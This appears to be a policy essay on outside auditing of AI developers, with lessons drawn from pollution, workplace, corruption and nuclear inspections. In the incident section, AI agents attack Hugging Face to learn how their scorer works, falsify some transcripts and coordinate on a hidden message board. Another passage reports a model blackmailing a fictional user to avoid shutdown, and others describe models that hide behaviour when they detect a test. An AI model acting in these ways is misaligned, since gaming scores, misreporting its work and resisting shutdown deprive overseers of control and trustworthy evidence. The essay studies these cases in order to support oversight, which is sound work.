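A 2026 successor, *AuditBench* by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses many more models, 56 in total. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. Several models share each behaviour, so the set contains fewer than 56 independent flaws. The researchers gave an AI agent various tools and measured how often it identified the hidden behaviour. Some tools that performed well on their own did little to help the agent. This matters because many assessors now rely on agents for part of their work.

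### What six days at OpenAI established

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no planted answer to check their findings against. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents taking ExploitGym separate, but METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for a way to pass anyway. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This was an unusually direct case of Goodhart's law, because the agents were pursuing the score itself. Some also experimented with falsifying their own records, and METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts (records of an agent's actions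 and reasoning) contained small falsifications.

The agreed scope excluded several important questions. METR did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies.

Other questions were within scope, but METR couldn't fully settle them. It couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. It found no sign that agents had successfully deleted or rewritten records, but couldn't rule it out. It also couldn't rule out that it had been misled by its own AI assistants, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents.

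METR also didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It acknowledged that this concern affected some of its judgements during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

More days on site would have let people check more of the assistants' work, but would not have widened the scope or brought back the deactivated model.

### Access is not evidence

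Several developers have now promised to let assessors see their internal operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title and considers how to ensure that the results are useful. Access is an input that gives an assessor the chance to collect evidence, which may be incomplete or irrelevant.

The Hugging Face investigation shows the difference. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how agents carried out the attack, but they were a poor basis for estimating what share of agents took part, because the search was more likely to find agents that did. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

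The investigators then tested how complete the larger set was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. METR concluded from this that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The investigators had much better evidence by the end, although they were in the same building with the same permission to ask questions throughout.

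Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests three questions for judging any evaluation: what somebody is claiming about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Even an assessor with full access to a developer's offices could run a test that doesn't support the claim. For example, touring a monitoring system provides little evidence that it catches dangerous agents. An assessor would learn more by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the system flags.

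### What followed, and what the investigation caused

The investigation can't be credited with all the important decisions OpenAI made after the attack, because some came too early. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026), OpenAI said its immediate response to the incident was to pause work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. The investigators didn't agree their terms with OpenAI until 29 July.

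On 18 August, two days after the investigators' last visit, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The investigators had already given OpenAI private reports, so they could have influenced the hold. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two other reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack itself, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

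There is stronger evidence that the outside assessment influenced OpenAI's technical report of late August. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 29 July that the assessment would inform that report. The report sets out plans for tighter network security, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. Since the investigators' scope excluded remedies, their findings may have shaped OpenAI's account of what happened more than these plans.

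In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with four embedded assessors. The August visits may have shown the company that such work was practical. But thezvi reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep the commitments it had made at the White House, and Altman had made his own promise in response to a pledge by Anthropic.

The effects that people can most confidently attribute to the investigation are smaller. OpenAI assembled a much larger set of transcripts because the investigators had pointed out gaps, and the public received an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI hadn't written. OpenAI was already examining its own logs and working with the security company CrowdStrike, so it might well have made the same decisions without the investigation. If OpenAI had written down its plans on 28 July, people could have compared them with its later decisions to see the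 investigation's effect more easily.

### Do test results carry over to real use?

A test can accurately measure how a model behaves in a laboratory and still poorly predict what happens outside it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as researchers move from single models to systems of several agents, because more things can affect the result.

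Even small changes in setting can change test results. Most tests use an API, the connection programmers use to reach a model, while the public mostly uses a chat window. Encarnación and colleagues put 401 questions about safety and social bias to the same OpenAI model through both, with and without web search. Without search, the chat version was about two or three percentage points less accurate on both sets of questions. Turning on search reduced accuracy by up to eight points and, on one set, left the chat version more accurate than the API version. The study used multiple-choice questions and one company's product, so it can't show how much results would shift in tests of hacking or deception.

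A more serious problem, which Apollo Research (2026) also raises, is that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. In the release example, with a 10% chance of danger, a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems is worth 4.48. If half of the dangerous systems recognise the test and hide their behaviour, the test catches only 40%, and its value falls to 0.48. A seeded-fault test wouldn't reveal this drop unless some of the planted systems also hid their behaviour when they detected a test.

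Tests can exaggerate danger as well. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI criticised many tests of scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Most news coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The researchers defended such tests as a way to find out what a model might do. That is reasonable, but the results can't show how often a model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

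The Hugging Face attack also took place under unusual conditions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were operating with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's technical report claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. The attack is strong evidence about the danger inside the company, where the safeguards were reduced, but if OpenAI's claim is right, it is weaker evidence about the danger from the public products.

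Many outside tests couldn't have detected that danger because assessors have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo carries out embedded assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

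For common failures, developers and assessors can measure how well test results predict failures in real use. An assessor could predict from its tests that a model will fail in a certain way no more than once in 1,000 requests, and the developer could then review a random sample of real requests. Finding no failures in 3,000 requests would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Checking a rate of one in a million would take about three million requests, so this method is of little use for the rarest dangers.

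### Records to keep

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on embedded assessors to be transparent about their methods, their findings, their access and the terms of their work. To judge an assessor's effect later, people would also need to know what the developer would have done without it. An assessor should therefore keep at least these records:

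- what the developer already knew, and what it planned to do, before it saw the results
- which data the assessor examined, who selected it, and what the developer refused to provide
- each flaw, how serious it was on a scale fixed in advance, and when the developer learned of it
- what the developer changed, the reason it gave, and the result of a retest with new examples
- how many planted flaws the assessor found, and how many clean systems it wrongly failed
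- what the assessor predicted about the model's behaviour after release, and what happened
- any harm or near miss that the testing itself caused

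## What do inspections in other fields show?

Even with complete records, we can't establish what a developer would have done without an assessor. In some other fields, researchers have estimated the equivalent by randomly choosing which sites inspectors visit or which auditor a company gets. If the groups are large and differ only by chance, the inspections probably caused later differences between them.

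### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The closest parallel to AI auditing is a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants for two years. They left 240 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

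- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

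Both groups still had audits, so the trial compared two ways of auditing, not auditing with no auditing.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, much less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors probably never took them. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary).

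Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors. This suggests that better incentives can improve the work of existing assessors, which is encouraging for AI because qualified assessors are scarce.

The old system also had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could ban those who cheated. Registers of AI auditors and plans to rotate them may likewise achieve little if developers still choose and pay their own auditors. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would take that choice away from developers.

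The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but Duflo and colleagues introduced them for every plant in the new system at once. The trial was also short, and in a longer one the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

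Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly above the limit. Accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution most where plants expected a penalty.

A second experiment supports this explanation. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same researchers report that raising government inspections from two to four a year led to more citations for violations, but not to a significant fall in pollution. They suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The result was preliminary and does not rule out a small effect. AI assessors face a similar problem, since the Belfer Center found no documented response to most of the significant risks evaluators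 had reported.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new audit system at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They could attempt this because other research had estimated the damage from pollution. They left out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution, so the net benefit may be smaller.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate. If inspectors choose workplaces they expect to be dangerous, for example, inspected workplaces will look more dangerous even if the inspections help.

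California's safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs fell by 26%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in injury rates runs from about 2% to 18%, so the true effect could be small or quite large. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put firms out of business.

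The study wasn't a full randomised trial. The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explains that the researchers didn't have the list the agency had drawn its inspections from, so they had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms in the same industries and regions. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms to visit. The department rated the evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

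A later study used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme covering 13,251 workplaces, most of them with high injury rates. Selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others over the year of selection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Inspectors never visited about 20% of the selected workplaces during those years but did visit 24% of the others, so the two groups differed less in inspections than planned.

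For the workplaces actually inspected, this analysis gives 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Using data from the same programme, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate 2.4 fewer over five years. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, or about $1,400 to $4,300 per serious injury prevented. The estimates differ by a factor of three even with a lottery of thousands of workplaces, though either cost looks like good value.

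Johnson and colleagues also calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully. They used years of injury records to identify those workplaces, and nobody has comparable records for choosing which AI developers to examine.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured the deterrent effect of audits in more than 600 Indonesian village road projects. Normally, about 4% of projects faced a government audit, but he told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain.

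Independent engineers then estimated the prices and quantities of everything used in each road, whether or not the village was in that group. Olken compared their estimates with the villages' official accounts to see how much money was missing. The threat of a guaranteed audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. According to *Controlling Corruption*, a summary of the trial, villages responded by using more materials in the roads.

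Many people considered the auditors' agency corrupt, so even a flawed assessor can have some deterrent effect. But the same summary puts corruption at more than 20% of reported budgets, so most of it remained. Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects themselves had less effect. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* reports that it reduced missing wages but not missing materials.

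The trial compared a 4% chance of an audit with near certainty, so it can't show whether a 20% chance would have worked almost as well. Olken also found that the audits led to more project jobs for officials' relatives, so some officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many of these firms are foreign, and some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the board's inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used this difference between countries to study the effect of inspections.

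One study compared foreign companies whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not. The two groups' audits looked similar before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

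These measures are all proxies for audit quality, because measuring it directly would require knowing every error in a company's accounts and whether the auditor should have found it. An overly cautious auditor might issue more warnings about healthy companies, which would look like an improvement on the first measure. Three different measures moved in the expected direction, which is reassuring, but excessive caution could affect all of them.

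Governments also didn't refuse access at random. If the countries that admitted inspectors were tightening their own accounting rules at the same time, the study could overstate the inspections' effect.

The result still suggests that checking auditors can change how they work, which supports proposals for an "auditor of auditors" in AI. The study would be harder to repeat in AI, though. A large developer usually sells similar models in many countries, so safeguards it adds because of one country's law may also protect people in the others. Comparing the countries would then show little difference, even if the law worked.

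### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its safeguards have no useful comparison group. Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons accept them, and those that stayed outside, such as India and Pakistan, often did so to keep the option of building a bomb.

The IAEA therefore sets a standard for detection instead of estimating how many bombs it has prevented. Inspectors aim for a high probability of detecting, within a set time, the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount a country might be able to make a bomb with. The time depends on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon.

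| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A country that wants 8 kg could empty four of them. If inspectors open 44 containers at random, the chance that they miss all four empty ones is

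(56 × 55 × 54 × 53) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 9%

They therefore have about a 91% chance of detecting the theft. Nobody needs to estimate how likely the country is to attempt it.

Detection is harder in a plant that processes material in bulk. Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between checks, and its measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 8 kg. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any apparent loss below about 13 kg. A real loss of 8 kg would then trigger an alarm only about 26% of the time. Inspectors can respond by measuring more often and adding cameras and seals.

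Even perfect detection at these sites would not prove that safeguards stop countries from building nuclear weapons. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. Many countries have since agreed to give inspectors wider access, but inspectors can still miss a hidden site. Detection also may not change what a country does. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If a country never diverts nuclear material, the safeguards may have deterred it, or it may never have wanted a bomb.

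An AI standard could borrow the idea of a required detection rate. For example, it might require assessors to have a 90% chance of finding a specified kind of hidden behaviour within 20 business days, and use planted flaws to check whether they do. But no one has agreed on an AI equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. A thief can also copy a model's weights without leaving any shortage for an inspector to find, and a model, unlike plutonium, may behave differently when it is being tested.

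### Which fields resemble AI?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They rated each field as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven conditions, including the potential harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking claims and the number of large companies in the market. They also estimated how many government audit staff each field would need if it were the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

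| Field | Average rating | Government staff at AI's 2024 size |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 600–900 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.50 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 |

The other two fields were large online platforms, rated 2.00, and the cybersecurity of defence contractors, rated 1.86.

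Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the ratings were high. Stein and colleagues argue that AI resembles nuclear power and aviation in that a few companies dominate the market, the risks are uncertain, and assessors may need to see information that would be dangerous if it leaked. They recommend that public bodies carry out the most sensitive tests of AI models, and that private auditors handle more routine work under public supervision. This could require hundreds of government staff in the United States.

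Their own ratings for AI vary enough to support other conclusions, ranging from 1.7 to 2.86 depending on how dangerous and concentrated AI turns out to be. The bottom of that range is closer to financial securities than to aviation, and the top is above nuclear cybersecurity. The staffing figures are also rough, since a larger industry doesn't necessarily need more audits.

Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the nine systems works. Governments may audit nuclear plants directly because this prevents accidents, or because voters demand it. So the comparison shows how governments have handled similar conditions, but not whether copying them would make AI safer.

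The Gujarat, California and Indonesia studies covered hundreds of similar sites with frequent, measurable problems. Nuclear power and aviation resemble AI more closely, but such studies are very difficult in those fields because they have few operators and disasters are rare.

### What a trial with ten developers could detect

Suppose a regulator randomly splits ten AI developers into two groups of five. Developers in the first group are assigned assessors paid from a common fund, while those in the second choose and pay their own. An independent team plants the same number of flaws in each developer's systems and records what share the assessors report.

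If all five assigned assessors report a larger share than any of the other five, the evidence is quite strong. There are 252 ways to choose five developers from ten, so if the payment system made no difference, the probability of this result would be one in 252. It would be one in 20 with six developers and one in six with four.

Smaller effects would be easy to miss. Suppose the share of flaws reported typically varies by 20 percentage points from one developer to another for unrelated reasons. A trial with five developers in each group would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 40 points. It would usually miss an effect of 23 points, the size of the fall in false reports in Gujarat. Planting more flaws in each developer's systems would help only a little, because most of the variation is between developers.

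No realistic trial could detect a change in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each developer in the second group has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and assigned assessors halve that risk. After ten years, the chance that neither group has had one is

0.99^50 × 0.995^50 ≈ 47%

To have an 80% chance of detecting the halved risk, the trial would need to observe nearly 70 catastrophes. At these rates, that would take about 900 years.

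The trial would therefore show at most that assigned assessors report more flaws or that developers fix more of them. Someone would still need other evidence to argue that those flaws could have led to a catastrophe.

Even the accuracy of reports is harder to measure in AI than it was in Gujarat, where the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. The engineers could show that an auditor's report was false by taking a second reading. AI has no agreed limit for most dangers, so two honest assessors can examine the same evidence and disagree about whether a model is safe enough. A trial could avoid this problem by checking whether assessors found planted flaws, but that wouldn't test their judgement about the overall risk.

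AI methods also change quickly. If assessors adopted a better test halfway through a two-year trial, a rise in the number of flaws found might be due to the test, not the payment system. The regulator would need to keep running the original test alongside the new one, even after it was too easy to be useful for anything else.

### Experiments that could still help

A regulator could get more data by assigning assessors to individual models instead of to developers. If ten developers each submitted four models a year, a two-year trial would include 80 audits. Each assessor could audit some models by assignment and others because the developer chose them for the job, so the regulator could compare the same assessor's reports under both systems, as in Gujarat. But a developer would probably apply what it learned from one audit to its next model, which would make the two systems look more alike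 than they are.

Staggered introduction would suit a system that a government already plans to apply to every developer. If there were ten developers, two chosen by lottery could join each quarter until all had joined. At any time before then, the regulator could compare developers already in the system with those still waiting, so general progress in AI wouldn't distort the result as it would in a before-and-after comparison. A state such as California, which is setting up its audit system anyway, could choose the order by lottery at little extra cost. Developers of the most dangerous models might need to join first, outside the lottery.

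Developers waiting to be audited might start fixing flaws early, and comparing them with audited developers would then understate the effect of the audits. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs of a similar effect in Gujarat. Late in the trial, engineers began rechecking readings at plants under the old rules too. Auditors who had recently been rechecked then reported more accurately at those plants, probably because they realised that rechecks could happen there.

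An experiment could also test for deterrence, as Olken did. The regulator would tell developers that some models, chosen at random, were certain to get a deep audit and that the others had a 10% chance. A separate team would examine all the models for a fixed set of flaws before any deep audit began. If the models certain to be audited had fewer flaws, the threat of an audit had probably led developers to fix some.

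Surprise visits could be random too. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could run their pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. An AI developer could similarly assign its best staff to a monitoring system just before an assessor arrives. If the system catches 90% of planted dangerous actions during announced visits and 60% during unannounced ones, the 60% figure is a better guide to how well it normally works.

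## Which reasons do not depend on avoided harm?

The treasurer of a sports club normally has to show the members its accounts because the money is theirs, even if she is honest and nobody expects to find any missing. Some arguments for checking AI developers work the same way. Their premise is that developers owe it to somebody to be checked, whether or not the check prevents any harm, so no estimate of avoided harm is needed. These arguments support outside checks in general, so the case for sharing those checks still needs another reason, such as lower cost.

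### Risks that people did not choose

One argument starts from the position of the people in danger:

1. AI developers expose people to a risk of serious harm that those people did not choose and cannot easily avoid.
2. Anyone who does this owes the people exposed reasonable care, and evidence of that care.
3. A developer's own word is weak evidence, because the developer profits from its models and controls the information about them.
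4. Therefore, developers owe these people evidence that somebody independent has examined.

People who use a chatbot accept some of its risks, but bystanders don't. The three companies whose systems Gemini entered, for example, had not agreed to take part in a test.

The duty of care needs more defence, because everybody imposes some risk on others. A ban on all unchosen risks would forbid driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because most people endangered by cars also benefit from road transport. The risks from AI are less balanced, because a few developers impose them on billions of people who impose no similar risk in return. Those people may gain better medicine or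 cheaper services, but without evidence about the risk they can't tell whether the exchange is good for them.

Suppose two developers take equally good precautions, but only one lets outsiders examine them. People exposed to the other developer's models are just as safe, but they still have grounds to complain because they lack the information they need to decide whether to object, avoid the product or demand stricter laws.

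### Power that answers to somebody else

Another argument concerns power:

1. The leading AI developers have great power over people who can't vote them out or easily escape their decisions.
2. Those who hold such power should answer to somebody other than themselves.
3. Customers and courts provide only part of this, because bystanders have no purchases to withhold and courts usually act after the harm.
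4. Therefore, an outside body should be able to question developers and judge their answers.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do, as with a slave whose master is kind. On this view, an AI developer's unchecked power over other people is wrong even if the developer behaves well, so the argument doesn't depend on avoided harm. It doesn't apply to a company like a bakery, whose customers can go elsewhere and whose decisions hardly affect anyone else.

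An assessor's report may not be enough to hold a developer to account. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences. An assessor can question and judge a developer, but the consequences usually have to come from a board, a regulator, a court or the public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

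Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one possible forum. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Reporting to the committee is better than reporting only to the managers whose work Transluce is checking, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governing structure.

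California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The court can order OpenAI to produce evidence and can impose penalties, but it has to hear OpenAI's side first, and the incidents in the lawsuit have already happened.

### Claims that others can check

Developers often say publicly that their models are safe enough to release. This supports a narrower argument:

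1. Developers publish claims about safety, and other people rely on them.
2. Anyone who makes such a claim should let a competent outsider check it.
3. The public can't check most of these claims, because the evidence is confidential.
4. Therefore, developers should show the evidence to independent assessors and let them publish their conclusions.

A check of this kind can be useful even if nobody knows what harm it prevented. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave the public a second opinion from people who had seen much more of the evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had also seen a private version of the report, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates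 the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

According to thezvi, Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI, one of which is that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case in the company's records would refute this claim. If Apollo finds none, the strength of the support for the claim depends on how likely its search was to find a case if one existed.

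Under this argument, a developer that makes no safety claims has nothing to check. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that documents its systems' limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses. A company that says little avoids this. A law could remove the advantage of silence by requiring every large developer to publish a safety case, but one of the other arguments would have to justify that law.

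Confidentiality also limits checks, as it did in METR's study of Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check.

METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second assessor with the same access could show whether the conclusions depend on who reads the evidence.

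### A public decision to have checks

The last argument appeals to democratic authority:

1. When people disagree about a risk, a legitimate public body may decide which checks to require, as long as it respects basic rights.
2. Such a body has decided that independent checks on AI developers should exist.
3. Therefore, officials and developers should carry them out, even if they would have weighed the costs differently.

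In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that laws deserve respect partly because they let people act together while they still disagree. People who disagree about the risk of a disaster may never convince each other, but they can still vote on what to do.

So far, public bodies have decided less than supporters of testing might like. California has created a register of auditors and a voluntary framework for verification. The governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should also require embedded assessors, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The White House Accord is a promise by companies, and The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. The joint statement backed by nearly 30 countries isn't a law either. None of these measures gives anyone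 the authority to demand a particular kind of deep audit.

Opinion surveys can show that people support checks on AI, but not that the checks work. Roughly three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require tests of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Survey questions that mention no price also can't show what people would pay for checks. Developers would still have duties to the people they put at risk if public opinion changed.

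Democratic authority has limits too. A legislature can abolish the checks it requires. Californian voters elect the people who regulate many of the leading developers, while people elsewhere face the same risks but cannot vote in those elections.

### What the open letter demands

The open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September 2026 sets out working conditions for assessors that fit these arguments. To provide credible evidence, assessors must be independent. The letter says developers shouldn't own or govern them, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find. It calls for several organisations with different expertise, free to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. To hold powerful companies to account, assessors should be able to speak directly to the board. They should also have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding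 that continues even if their findings are unflattering.

The table compares three of the letter's demands with Transluce's terms at OpenAI and with METR's terms for embedded work at Anthropic, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| | Open letter | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No reward that depends on the findings | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | None, but METR receives free access to models |
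| Publication | Full editorial control, with narrow and time-limited redactions | Editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and results about internal-only models stay private | No veto by Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions that METR may publicly question |
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments | Selected models, tests and records, which Transluce says is not "employee-like" access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |

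METR's terms come closer to the letter. They are also better than the terms of its study of Anthropic's research, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

Even good written terms can't remove an assessor's wish to be invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". The Indian Express reported that after their Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR and Redwood said that, apart from redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But emphasis affects what readers remember, so it is hard to distinguish helpful comments from pressure.

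Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that assessors shouldn't hold shares in the companies they evaluate. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic also considers pooled or government funding better than paying Accenture itself. Goodfire has a different tie to the company it assesses. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. An assessor that hopes for such an offer might be reluctant to embarrass the potential buyer, even if nobody pays it for a favourable result.

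Assessors can at least tell readers about the limits on their work. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo made the right to disclose these limits an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Such disclosure takes little effort and lets readers decide how much weight to give a report.

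More than 200 people have signed the letter. Several of them run or work for organisations that assess AI, so they would benefit from better terms and more work. The number of signatures therefore matters less than whether good arguments support the conditions.

### Trust and investment are benefits

Supporters also say that independent checks increase trust in AI and attract investment. Unlike the four arguments above, this is a claim about benefits that researchers can measure. They could show a certificate to a random half of a group of buyers and compare what the two halves would pay. The result would belong in a cost-benefit analysis, though if a certified developer just took sales from a rival, much of its gain would be a transfer rather than a net benefit.

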